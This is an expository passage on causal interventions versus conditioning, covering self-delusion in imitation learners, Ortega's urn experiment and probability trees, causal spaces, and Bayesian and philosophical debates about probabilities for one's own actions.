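Observations can also reveal θ without stating it. Vuorio and colleagues found this with a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew. The imitator saw an indicator of whether it was running too fast or too slowly. When the indicator was reliable, an imitator that conditioned on its own actions did as well as one trained on the expert's corrections. Swamy and colleagues had reported a gap between the two methods on this task. Vuorio and colleagues could not reproduce it, and suggest that the conditioning imitator in the earlier test may have had too few examples. To study self-delusion on the task, they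 made the indicator random 20 per cent of the time.

Conditioning is also harmless if there is no confounder, as when the expert tosses a coin or just likes the left box. In the second case, an imitator that conditions might form a false belief about its own taste, but it would still predict the prize correctly.

However, a confounder is easy to overlook because it can be the chooser's own future behaviour. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game that has no hidden information, in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses.

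We now train a model on players who choose at random, and use it to pick the cards that a winner would probably have picked. A random player who starts with a heart wins half the time, but one who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because the next two cards must also be diamonds. Winners therefore started with a heart twice as often as with a diamond, so the model starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and be certain to win. It favors hearts because it treats its first card as evidence that a random player will choose the other two.

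### When the action decides where the prize is

In all these cases something settles θ before the agent acts. Ortega and colleagues also consider what happens if the arrow runs the other way. Imagine that both boxes start out empty, and that an attendant waits for the player to choose one and then puts the prize in it. As in the world where the barometer drives the weather, reversing the arrow leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. But the causal model now has the factors P(a) and P(θ | a), and intervening on a removes only P(a). This leaves

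P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

An imitator that picks a box at random can now be certain that the prize is in that box, because its choice decides where the prize goes. The ticket that was worth £5 is now worth £10.

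## Interventions as choices made without hidden information

The imitator in the two-box game went wrong because it copied an expert who could see where the prize was. In Ortega's general account of intervention, an intervention is a choice a player makes without seeing an earlier move that would otherwise have guided her. It doesn't require anyone to override a mechanism, as someone does by pushing a barometer's needle.

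### The urn experiment

Two urns stand side by side. The left one holds three black balls and one white ball, and the right one holds one black ball and three white balls. An assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. A player then picks a side, and the assistant draws a ball from the urn on that side. The player represents the agent, and the assistant represents the world.

The player's instructions are to pick the left urn with probability 3/4 if the assistant has not swapped the urns, and the right urn with probability 3/4 if he has. In both cases the instructions favour the urn with mostly black balls.

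Suppose first that the urns are made of glass. The player sees whether the assistant swaps them, so she can follow her instructions exactly. The probability of no swap, a left pick and a black ball is then 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32, and the other seven outcomes follow in the same way. Call this distribution P.

Suppose the urns are opaque and the assistant decides in secret whether to swap them, so the player's instructions depend on something she doesn't know. Ortega has her pick left with the average of her two probabilities, 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Her pick then no longer varies with the swap, and the outcomes follow a different distribution, P′. She can't adopt an unrelated probability for picking left in ignorance, because the rules of probability require it to be this average. Adding a variable for whether she knows about the swap doesn't help, since she may not know the value of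 that variable either.

| Swap | Pick | Ball | Law P (she sees the swap) | Law P′ (she doesn't) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Left | Black | 9/32 | 3/16 |
| No | Left | White | 3/32 | 1/16 |
| No | Right | Black | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| No | Right | White | 3/32 | 3/16 |
| Yes | Left | Black | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| Yes | Left | White | 3/32 | 3/16 |
| Yes | Right | Black | 9/32 | 3/16 |
| Yes | Right | White | 3/32 | 1/16 |

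Over a long series of rounds, 5/8 of the balls drawn would be black with glass urns, compared with half with opaque ones.

Say the player picks left without having seen the first stage. If she conditions on her pick under P, she gets

P(swap | left) = (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4

Before she picked, a swap had probability 1/2. If picking changed that probability, she would have to believe that her own blind pick was evidence about what the assistant had done earlier, which Ortega considers contrary to common sense. Under P′ the same calculation gives (1/16 + 3/16) / (1/2) = 1/2, so her belief doesn't change.

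### Information sets

Game theorists could describe the player's position long before Pearl introduced his notation. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern drew a game as a tree in which each node belongs to the player whose turn it is. To represent hidden moves, they grouped nodes into information sets. Each set contains nodes that belong to the same player and that she can't tell apart when she moves.

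With glass urns, the player has two separate nodes, one after a swap and one after no swap, and she can behave differently at each. With opaque urns, the two nodes form one information set. A strategy then has to give the same probabilities at both nodes, because a player can't act on a difference that she can't see. If q(pick) stands for those shared probabilities, the law of the game is

P(swap) × q(pick) × P(ball | swap, pick)

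This is what remains after deleting the arrow from the swap to the pick in a causal graph. When she conditions on the pick, q cancels, so her beliefs are the same whether she picks left half the time or always.

Hiding the move also changes what she should do. Suppose she wins £10 for a black ball. With glass urns she should always choose the urn with mostly black balls, and she wins three times out of four. With opaque urns she can't do this, and she wins half the time whichever side she chooses.

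Ortega concludes that the moves in such a game are interventions, and he is surprised that people so rarely mention this. Pearl wanted to describe what happens when somebody manipulates a system, whereas Ortega uses the same operation as a bookkeeping device to keep hidden information out of the player's choices. He treats a subject's whole experience as a game of this kind between herself and the world, and also links this idea to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In *Measure-Theoretic Causality* he compares it to a robot's dream in which a friend describes his trouble with a coffee machine. The robot's own model generates both sides of the conversation, yet the story surprises the robot because the model keeps the friend's memories separate from what the robot is supposed to know.

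This account depends on the information sets being correct. If the player had a partly reliable hunch about the swap, like the imitator's hunch about the box, she would pick left more often at one node than at the other, which the rules for information sets don't allow. Ortega's conclusion that a subject never learns from her own actions, only from their effects, therefore holds only if her choice probabilities are the same at every node in an information set.

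### The operation on a probability tree

A probability tree shows how an experiment can unfold. Each node is a state the experiment can reach, and each branch leading out of it has a probability. A path from the root to a tip is one complete run, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along its branches. In the urn tree, the first node branches on the swap, the next two on the pick, and the next four on the ball.

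To intervene on an event such as "the player picks left", Ortega modifies the tree and then updates on it:

1. Find the critical bifurcations. At these nodes, at least one branch leads only to runs that are incompatible with the event, and at least one other branch can still lead to a compatible run.
2. At each critical bifurcation, set the probability of the branches that lead only to incompatible runs to zero.
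3. Renormalise the other branches at that node, by dividing each probability by their sum.
4. Condition on the event in the modified tree.

For a left pick, the critical bifurcations are the two nodes where the player picks. The probability of "left" rises from 3/4 to 1 at the node after no swap, and from 1/4 to 1 at the node after a swap. The root comes before these nodes, and its two branches keep their probabilities of 1/2 each.

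Plain conditioning removes the same runs, but afterwards it rescales all the survivors by the same factor. In Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, the doctoral thesis where the urn experiment first appears, this is the contrast between the two updates: an observation rescales the whole tree at once, and an action rescales separately within each possible past. The two methods give these probabilities after a left pick:

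| Swap | Ball | Before, under P | After conditioning | After intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Black | 9/32 | 9/16 | 3/8 |
| No | White | 3/32 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| Yes | Black | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Yes | White | 3/32 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| Probability of a swap | | | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Next the assistant draws a ball, and the player may treat its colour as ordinary evidence. If it is black, the probability of a swap falls from 1/2 to

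(1/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 1/4

and if it is white, it rises to 3/4. A player who had also counted her pick as evidence would put a swap at 1/10 after a black ball. After a white ball she would be back at 1/2, as if she had learned nothing.

The law P′ is the average of two modified trees, one for a left pick and one for a right pick, with a weight of 1/2 each. The player can use P′ to predict the whole experiment before she picks, but afterwards only the tree for her pick applies.

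The tree also records the order of events, which the list of eight probabilities does not. The law P would be the same if the player picked first, with even odds, and the assistant then swapped the urns with probability 1/4 after a left pick and 3/4 after a right pick. In that tree the only critical bifurcation for "left" is the root, and intervening gives a swap a probability of 1/4, just as conditioning does, because the assistant now responds to her pick, like the attendant who put the prize in the chosen box. Ortega therefore distinguishes an event, which is a statement about the outcome, from a realisation, which is a state that the experiment passes through on the way to an outcome. "The player picks left" is a single event, but in the original tree it can come about through two realisations.

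An intervention can also aim at an event that involves several variables. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* gives the example of steering a car to the left. The driver decides on the turn as a whole, and the smaller movements of the wheel and pedals follow. In a tree, such an action may require changes at several critical bifurcations along the same path.

### When the direction of causation is unknown

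The player with the urns at least knows which event comes first. Ortega also considers an extraterrestrial visitor who has just come across a barometer and doesn't know whether the weather drives the needle or the needle drives the weather. The visitor gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. The probabilities are those of the earlier barometer example, where the reading matches the weather three quarters of the time. (Ortega's essay pairs low pressure with sunshine, the reverse of real weather, so rain and sunshine trade places in his calculation.)

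The visitor's tree branches at the root on which hypothesis is true. Under one hypothesis, it branches next on the weather and then on the reading. Under the other, this order is reversed.

As before, each combination of weather and reading has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the visitor learns nothing about the direction from looking alone. After seeing a low reading and sunshine, for instance, the visitor still gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

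Now the visitor pushes the needle to "low" before looking at the sky. The event "low" has three critical bifurcations. Two are on the side where the weather comes first, one after rain and one after sunshine, and the third is on the side where the needle comes first. After the change, all three lead to "low" with certainty. The hypotheses still have a probability of 1/2 each, because the root comes before every bifurcation the visitor changed.

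Then the visitor looks up and sees sunshine. If the weather drives the needle, pushing it had no effect on the sky, and sunshine had probability 1/2. If the needle drives the weather, a low needle made sunshine unlikely, with probability 1/4. Bayes' rule gives

P(weather drives needle | do(low), sunshine) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

Neither update on the low reading changed the probabilities of the hypotheses, but the weather was evidence about them only after the push. If it had rained, the visitor would instead have raised the probability that the needle drives the weather to 3/5.

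A single trial is weak evidence, but the visitor can repeat it on other days. Sunshine doubles the odds that the weather drives the needle, and rain multiplies them by 2/3. If that hypothesis is true, about half the days will be sunny whatever the visitor does. After ten sunny days and ten rainy ones, the odds are (2 × 2/3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, which is a probability of about 95 per cent.

### Why one causal graph is not enough

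Each of the visitor's hypotheses has a causal graph, with an arrow from the weather to the needle in one and from the needle to the weather in the other. It is harder to draw a single graph for the visitor's whole state of mind. That graph must include the hypothesis as a hidden variable, because the visitor is learning about it. But this variable determines which way an arrow points, and the standard rules for causal graphs only cover arrows that are already in place. Equations have the same problem, because the hypothesis determines whether the model includes an equation for the needle in terms of the weather or the reverse. One can't calculate the effect of an intervention until the equations are complete.

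Drawing an arrow from "whichever comes first" to "whichever comes second" would keep the arrow's direction fixed, but we could not then represent pushing the needle as an intervention on the causal graph. Such an intervention sets a variable chosen in advance, whereas pushing the needle would set the second variable under one hypothesis and the first under the other. A tree avoids this problem because its critical bifurcations can be in different places on different branches.

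A statistician can still solve the visitor's problem with graphs by using one for each hypothesis, giving each graph a probability, and applying Bayes' rule to the collection. She will also get 2/3. The advantage of the tree is that it treats the hypothesis as a variable like any other. The hypothesis can then have causes of its own, and an agent with the power to set it could choose which physics applies.

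The earlier paper *Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) uses the same method to apply what is learned about one device to another. A box has a green light and a red light that tend to be on together, and a switch that can override the green one. Seeing both lights on gives no evidence about which light controls the other. Switching the green light on and then seeing the red one come on raises the probability that green controls red from 1/2 to 3/5, by the same calculation as for the needle and the rain.

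A cable connects the box to an untested second device, which has a green spinner and a red spinner. If the experimenter assumes that the same color controls the other in both devices, her probability of 3/5 applies to the spinners too. If she instead treats all four combinations of causal directions as equally probable, she learns nothing about the spinners from the lights. Ortega concludes that learning about causes requires both interventions and prior restrictions on which causal explanations are possible, and he leaves open where those restrictions come from.

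When interventions are expensive, an experimenter needs to decide which one to try first. Herlau (2022), in *Active learning of causal probability trees*, puts the competing hypotheses into one tree, as Ortega does, and computes in advance how much each possible intervention should shift the evidence between them. When he scores the hypotheses against the data, he leaves out every branch that the experimenter forced, so the experimenter's own choices don't count as evidence. The branch probabilities are also unknown in his setting, and most priors over them would make passive data favour one causal direction, so he chooses priors for which passive data favour neither.

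He tested the method on a collection of small data sets about real causes and effects. Starting from 50 passive observations, it needed about 19 interventions to find the direction of causation, compared with 28 for an earlier method and 31 for interventions chosen at random.

### Causal spaces

Mathematicians usually define probability with a probability space. It consists of a set Ω (omega) of possible outcomes, a collection of events, which are sets of outcomes, and a measure that gives each event a probability. If an event is in the collection, so is its complement. The space doesn't specify which events come first.

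Ortega replaces the collection of events with a smaller set R of realisations, and calls the result a causal space, (Ω, R, P). In the urn experiment, Ω is the set of all eight outcomes. The realisations include Ω itself, which is the root of the tree, the set of four outcomes with a swap, the set of two outcomes with a swap and a left pick, and each outcome on its own. "The player picks left" is not a realisation, because it contains only some of the outcomes from each half of the tree.

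Four axioms make R a tree. R contains Ω, and any two realisations are either nested or have no outcome in common. If one realisation lies inside another, other realisations make up the rest of the larger one. Finally, R contains the limit of any endless sequence of nested realisations. A realisation comes before any other that it contains, so the order of causes is the order of nesting. The measure P gives the probability of moving from a realisation to a later one.

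Ortega proves that every ordinary event can be recovered as a union of realisations, and that the probabilities on the tree determine the ordinary probability measure. But different causal spaces can produce the same probability space, as the two versions of the urn experiment do.

He defines the intervention with a single equation. If U is a realisation and V is a later one that is still compatible with the chosen event, the new probability P′ satisfies

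P′(V | U) × G(U, V) = P(V | U)

Here P′ is the measure after one particular intervention, not the average law in the urn table. G, which Ortega calls the gain, is a product with one factor for each bifurcation between U and V. Each factor is the total probability of the branches at that bifurcation that can still lead to the event. For a left pick followed by a black ball, G is 3/4 on the path without a swap and 1/4 on the path with one. The new probabilities are 9/32 ÷ 3/4 = 3/8 and 1/32 ÷ 1/4 = 1/8, as in the table above. Conditioning would instead divide both 9/32 and 1/32 by 1/2.

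The version in the 2010 thesis was more limited, with finitely many outcomes and a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions. Every branch settled its questions in the same order, so it could not represent the visitor's problem. In the later version, the order can differ between branches and R can be infinite, but only countably so, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Ortega imposes this limit so that the collection of events is always well defined. It excludes a barometer whose reading can be any real number, although causal graphs handle such variables routinely. The tree could include the barometer only if its readings came in discrete steps.

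The term "causal space" has since acquired a second meaning. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) defines a causal space as an ordinary probability space with a family of causal kernels, which specify what happens after each intervention. This definition takes the kernels as given, whereas Ortega derives the effects of interventions from the order of events in a tree. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) develops the 2023 version further.

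### Computing with trees

Ortega's definitions do not specify how to find the critical bifurcations. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, including Ortega, give procedures for this in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020). They credit the statistician Glenn Shafer with being the first to treat causality using probability trees, in 1996. Shafer did not define interventions on the trees, but Christiane Görgen and Jim Smith later did, independently of Ortega.

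The algorithms first find the smallest set of nodes at which it becomes clear whether an event has happened. For a left pick, these are the four nodes just after the pick, two where the event is true and two where it is false. The critical nodes are the parents of the false ones. To condition on the event, the algorithms remove the false nodes and pass the surviving probability back to the root. To intervene, they remove the same nodes but rescale probabilities only at the critical nodes.

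An event can be any combination of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", including statements about order, such as "the weather comes before the reading". The right action may therefore depend on the branch. If the visitor wants the reading to match the weather, the intervention sets the needle in branches where the weather comes first and sets the weather in branches where the needle comes first.

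The program must also handle branches of probability zero. In the two-box game, the expert never opens the wrong box. If an imitator opens box 1, then at the node where the prize is in box 2, the only compatible branch has probability zero, and rescaling it means dividing zero by zero. Ortega's proof that an intervention has a unique result excludes such cases. Genewein and colleagues divide the probability equally among the compatible branches, a choice they call arbitrary. Here there is only one such branch, so it receives all the probability, and the imitator's belief about the prize correctly stays at 1/2.

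Two interventions give the same result in either order, and so do two observations, but swapping an intervention with an observation can change it. If the visitor pushes the needle down and then sees sunshine, the probability that the weather drives the needle is 2/3. If the visitor sees the sunshine first and then pushes the needle, the probability stays at 1/2, because sunshine seen before the push is not evidence about the push's effect. A program that runs an agent therefore has to enter actions and observations in the order they occurred.

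The third operation is for questions about what would have happened. Suppose the visitor sees sunshine and wonders whether it would have rained if the needle had been low. The program conditions on the sunshine, sets the needle to "low", and then restores the original probabilities for everything after the needle. If the weather drives the needle, the weather comes before the needle, so the sunshine remains. If the needle drives the weather, the program discards the sunshine, and rain has probability 3/4. The two hypotheses are still equally probable, so the probability that it would have rained is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

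Each operation takes time proportional to the number of nodes, but the trees can be enormous. A tree with twenty yes-or-no variables has more than a million leaves. A causal graph of the same variables is often far smaller, because a missing arrow means that some combinations need not be listed separately, and the tree algorithms do not yet exploit such savings. Someone can use a tree to decide what to conclude after an intervention, but trees lack an equivalent of Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out whether observations alone are enough to estimate an intervention's effect.

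## Whether subjective probability needs an added operation

The player with the urns updates differently on what she sees and on what she does. Textbook Bayesian theory has only the first kind of update. Ortega concludes that the theory describes a passive subject, who draws inferences from what she observes, and that it needs causal interventions to describe a subject who also acts. If he is right, degrees of belief and Bayes' rule are not a complete account of how a person should reason.

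He arrives at this partly by matching Lacan's theory of the self with probability theory, item by item. Lacan's "real", the unintelligible source of outside disturbances, corresponds to the distribution that generates the data. The "symbolic", a fixed network of signs, corresponds to the probability space, which contains every yes-or-no question the subject can ask. The "imaginary", the subject's picture of herself and the world, corresponds to her hypotheses. Lacan's *objet petit a* has no counterpart in ordinary probability theory. On Ortega's reading, it is a break in a chain of signs that the subject afterwards takes to be her own doing. He pairs it with the intervention, which breaks the link between an action and its earlier causes.

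The mathematics doesn't depend on the parallel with Lacan, and Ortega points out that his axioms are neutral about their interpretation. He also admits that Lacan's writing is very hard to understand and that critics have long disputed whether psychoanalysis is a science. Without the parallel, the tree of realisations, the rule for changing it at the critical bifurcations, and the proof that the tree yields ordinary events and probabilities all still stand. The parallel only adds a reason for suspecting that Bayesian theory lacks something, and the urn experiment is a better reason.

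### Conditioning in a different model

A Bayesian can answer that the urn experiment reveals a bad model and not a missing operation. The law P describes a player who sees the swap. A player who can't see it should have started from P′, and then she needs only Bayes' rule. After a left pick, P′ leaves the probability of a swap at 1/2. If the ball is then black, conditioning gives

P′(swap | left, black) = (1/16) / (1/16 + 3/16) = 1/4

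and if it is white, the probability is 3/4. Intervening on P gave the same numbers.

The agreement holds in general because the probability of an action chosen in ignorance of θ cancels when the player conditions on that action, as it did with the information sets. In a longer game, this probability can depend on everything she has seen and done so far, but it still cancels because it doesn't depend on θ.

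The two sides therefore agree on the answers but disagree about how the player gets from P to P′. Ortega treats this step as an operation on the player's model, while the Bayesian says she chooses the right model before calculating. But the Bayesian might also want a single model that covers both glass and opaque urns, so that the player could move between the two laws by conditioning.

The natural way to build such a model is to add a variable, which Ortega calls KnowsSwap. When its value is "yes", the player follows her original instructions, and when it is "no", she picks each side with probability 1/2. Conditioning on "no" then produces P′. Ortega objects that the player may not know the value of KnowsSwap. In that case she can't follow instructions that depend on it, and the model needs another variable, KnowsKnowsSwap, and then another, without end.

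This regress starts only if the player can't tell whether she knows about the swap, and in the urn experiment she can tell. If she faces opaque urns and has no idea whether the assistant swapped them, she knows that she doesn't know. Ortega's remedy relies on the same fact, because game theory assumes that a player always knows which information set she is in, even though she can't tell apart the positions inside it. In a game that might use either kind of urn, she would have one information set for seeing a swap, one for seeing that there was none, and one for opaque urns. She would know which of these she was in, so she would know the value of KnowsSwap.

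She might forget it later, but ordinary probability can handle that. Suppose a coin toss decides between glass and opaque urns, and an hour afterwards she remembers picking left but not which urns she had. Her chance of picking left was 5/8 if there was no swap (halfway between 3/4 and 1/2) and 3/8 if there was one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a swap is now 3/8, between the 1/4 that P gives and the 1/2 that P′ gives. This is the right answer because her pick may have been informed, and treating it as an intervention would discard that evidence.

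### What the enlarged models take as given

Two proposals from statistics represent interventions in a model without adding a new rule for updating. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds a regime indicator, a variable F that records how a treatment comes about. F = 1 means that somebody imposes the treatment, F = 0 means that somebody withholds it, and F = ∅ means that outside influences determine whether it is given. In the earlier hospital example, F = ∅ for the old records, and F = 1 when the new doctor, who can't tell severe cases from mild ones, gives the drug.

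In that example, all regimes are assumed to have the same proportion of severe cases and the same chance of recovery for a patient of a given severity on a given treatment. Severity affects who gets the drug only when F = ∅. Plain conditioning then gives the right recovery rate both for the old records and for the new doctor's patients. In Dawid's approach, such assumptions about what stays the same are the whole causal content of a model, and the arrows in its graph add no more.

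The regime indicator F resembles KnowsSwap, except that Dawid gives it no probability. He uses it as a label that selects a distribution, as an action does in the indexed models of control theory. The model therefore can't represent uncertainty about F, and the regress can't start. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) points out that some of Dawid's later proofs treat regime indicators as independent random variables, which his own rules forbid. Dawid calls this a trick that the proofs could do without, and his conclusions stand according to the 2023 paper as well.

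Dawid treats a person's own decisions the same way. A woman with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin. Her choice has no probability distribution. She needs only two distributions for how long the headache will last, one for each choice, and can estimate them from other people's headaches if she regards those as similar to hers. Formally, her probabilities for the whole group, herself included, must stay the same if its members are reordered. Statisticians call this judgement exchangeability, and its theory comes from de Finetti. If her headache is unusually severe, she may need a different comparison group, which could give different distributions. Dawid accepts that there is no objective distribution for her to discover.

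In *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) draw the causal graph twice. The first copy describes the world that produced the data. The second describes the world after the intervention, so they delete the arrows into the treatment and fix its value. Apart from the treatment, each variable has the same unknown parameters in both copies. For example, the recovery rate of mild cases on the drug may be unknown, but it is the same in both copies. They use data from the first world to update beliefs about the parameters by Bayes' rule, then use those beliefs to predict outcomes in the second.

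They test this on an invented table of 850 patients. Overall, 56 per cent recover on treatment A and 54 per cent on treatment B. But B does better in each of the two groups of patients, with recovery rates of 50 per cent against 25 in one and 90 per cent against 80 in the other. Which treatment is better depends on whether the group influences the treatment or the reverse.

| Assumption | Method | Recovery on A | Recovery on B |
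|---|---|---|---|
| Group influences treatment | do-calculus | 43.8% | 63.6% |
| Group influences treatment | Bayes' rule | 43.9% | 63.0% |
| Treatment influences group | do-calculus | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Treatment influences group | Bayes' rule | 55.5% | 53.9% |

The two methods agree except for small differences due to the Bayesian prior, which shrink as data accumulate. But the two assumptions fit the table equally well and favour opposite treatments.

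Bayes' rule can therefore replace the do-calculus here, but only because the modeller has put the causal assumption into the second graph. She has to decide which parameters the two worlds share, and she can't learn this from the table. The treatment in the second world also has no probability, since Lattimore and Rohde model it as a constant that the intervention sets.

Lattimore and Rohde's method can give an answer even when a hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome and the do-calculus gives none. The data show how often each combination of treatment and outcome occurs, but the effect of an intervention is a different function of the same hidden parameters. Only the prior connects the two, so the prior still matters however much data there is. Lattimore and Rohde warn that in some cases the data will add nothing.

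| | How beliefs change | What the approach takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Intervening on actions, conditioning on observations | The order of events, and which moves are the subject's own |
| Dawid | Conditioning within a regime | What counts as a manipulation, and what stays the same across regimes |
| Lattimore and Rohde | Conditioning in a doubled model | Which parameters the two worlds share, and a treatment set from outside |

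All three approaches rely on a distinction between what happens and what somebody does, which a single distribution over events doesn't contain. Ortega is right that Bayesian theory needs an addition if the theory consists of one probability space and Bayes' rule. If the theory also includes the judgement of which model to use, he overstates the case, because the distinction can be made when choosing the model. His operation is still useful when one model has to cover players who see different things, since applying it to the same tree gives the right law for each player.

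### How choices measure beliefs

The woman with the headache has no probability for taking the aspirin, but under P′ the player with the urns has a probability of 1/2 for picking left. Whether people can have probabilities for their own acts depends partly on what those probabilities would measure.

De Finetti defined subjective probability in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and a woman would buy or sell it for £3. Her probability of rain is then 3/10. If her prices for various tickets break the rules of probability, someone can trade with her so that she loses money whatever happens.

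Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, saw a problem with money bets because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many, so he measured beliefs and values together. He first looked for a proposition that the person believes to degree 1/2 and whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. She must not mind which of two prizes she gets if it is true and which if it is false. Gambles on this proposition show how much more she values one thing than another, and he could then use those values to measure her other beliefs.

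In 1954, Savage started from preferences between acts, where an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Leaving an umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and having nothing to carry if it doesn't. Savage proved that if a person's preferences over all acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a probability distribution over states. She always favours the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from this distribution and a utility for each consequence. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes the theorem to show only that we can describe a consistent decision-maker as if she had these probabilities, which need not be her actual degrees of belief.

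Savage's probabilities apply only to states. An act is a function that the person chooses, not a proposition that might turn out true or false, so it has no probability. Richard Jeffrey removed this distinction in 1965. In his theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and a person can have a probability for any of them, including "I take the umbrella". She rates an act by P(outcome | a), as evidential decision theory requires, and the usual definition of that quantity is

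P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a)

This formula works only if the act has a probability greater than zero. Jeffrey's agent can therefore treat her own act as evidence about the state of the world, which she cannot do in Savage's framework.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn proposed that an adequate model of decision must not contain subjective probabilities for acts, even implicitly. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) applies his principle to games and concludes that players can't meaningfully assign probabilities to their own future moves. Isaac Levi summed up a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction." Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* examines two arguments for Levi's view, one about betting and one about usefulness.

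The betting argument starts from de Finetti's way of measuring belief. In an example from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, a woman can have red or white wine with dinner. Suppose red is worth £2 more to her than white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she drinks white.

| Ticket pays | Price | Net gain if she drinks white | Her best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £8.50 | £1.50 | Refuse the ticket and drink red |
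| £100 | £85 | £15 | Buy the ticket and drink white |

Both tickets cost 85 per cent of what they pay. If the tickets were about rain, she would buy both or refuse both, depending on whether her probability of rain was above or below 85 per cent. Here she buys one and refuses the other, because her choice depends only on whether the net gain exceeds £2. Her choices therefore don't reveal a betting rate that could serve as her probability of drinking white.

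The second argument is that a probability for her own act would be useless even if she had one. She needs to know how much she would enjoy each wine, and the fact that she will probably drink red is no reason to drink it.

Defenders of act probabilities can accept this last point. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply according to which "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But this is no reason to ban such probabilities, as long as they play no part in calculating an act's value. The calculation uses the probabilities of outcomes on the supposition that the agent performs the act, and these don't depend on how likely she is to perform it. The philosopher James Joyce similarly thinks that beliefs about our own acts don't justify those acts, but that no plausible account of human freedom can do without such beliefs. He also rejects the betting argument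 because he thinks it relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

The wine tickets support Joyce on measurement, because the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. A bet on catching a train has the same defect, because a passenger who stands to win £1,000 will run faster. Yet passengers plainly have opinions about whether they will catch their trains. Rabinowicz also concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction, and he doubts that the thesis would matter as much for theories of choice as its supporters claim. Levi defends both the thesis and its importance in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, an essay for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday.

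Hájek asks more generally whether there are propositions to which a rational person can't assign a probability. If Spohn and Levi were right, there would be such propositions whenever someone deliberated. That would threaten the formula for conditional probability and everything that relies on it. Hájek thinks that their thesis is false and so doesn't pose this threat.

A person who had no probabilities for her own acts, however, could not fall into self-delusion, because the error requires multiplying by a factor P(a | θ). This wouldn't help the imitator in the two-box game, because it chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions. It therefore has probabilities for its actions by design, whether or not a deliberating person can have them.

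Probabilities for acts can also play a part in deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which a person's leaning towards an act is evidence about the world. Suppose a man wants to avoid a colleague who is good at guessing which of two cafés he will choose. If he notices himself leaning towards the north café, he has reason to think his colleague will be there, which makes the south café look better. In Skyrms's model, his probability for the south café then rises at a rate proportional to its advantage in expected utility. He keeps adjusting until neither café looks better. He treats his probability for an act as evidence about his colleague, not as a reason to do it.

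Part of the dispute is about words. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the thesis holds if probabilities are defined by choices, as in Ramsey's theory, but a trivial extension of that theory makes the thesis fail. The paper also argues that Joyce agrees with the thesis in substance but uses words such as "intention" and "belief" differently. Both sides rely on what philosophers call transparency, the idea that a person who asks herself what she intends to do normally answers by considering what to do, not by examining herself for evidence.

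*Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes a related distinction. A decision, like a prediction, gives someone a view of her own future, but it rests on her reasons for acting and not on evidence. She can also predict an action without deciding on it. Suppose a student volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists control her thoughts through a chip in her brain. They tell her they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and she believes them. She predicts that she will go for a walk, although she hasn't decided to.

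Ortega distinguishes an evidential use of probability, which measures how plausible something is to an observer, from a generative use, which describes how a process produces its results. His probabilities for the player's picks are generative. When she picks left with probability 1/2, she is following a procedure, as if tossing a coin, rather than predicting herself from evidence. Spohn and Levi's arguments are about the evidential use, so they don't count against his model.

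### Causal beliefs from preferences

The approaches of Ortega, Dawid, and Lattimore and Rohde all assume some causal structure. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove in *Subjective Causality* that, under certain conditions, a subjectivist can treat this structure as a belief and infer it from a person's choices, as Savage did with probabilities.

Halpern and Piermont's decision-maker ranks interventions, such as setting an interest rate to 5 per cent, and conditional plans, such as "if inflation is high, raise the rate, and otherwise do nothing". If her ranking satisfies their axioms, three things together explain it: a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others; a probability distribution over the background conditions, which the equations don't explain; and a utility for each complete outcome. She prefers one action to another exactly when the first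 has higher expected utility. Halpern and Piermont also work out when only one causal model fits her preferences.

One axiom, called cancellation, requires an agent's ranking to be consistent across lists of plans. If two lists of the same length prescribe the same interventions the same number of times in every possible situation, the agent can't rank every plan in the first list at least as high as the corresponding plan in the second, and one of them strictly higher. This axiom is enough to construct a set of states and a utility representation, but the result has no causal structure.

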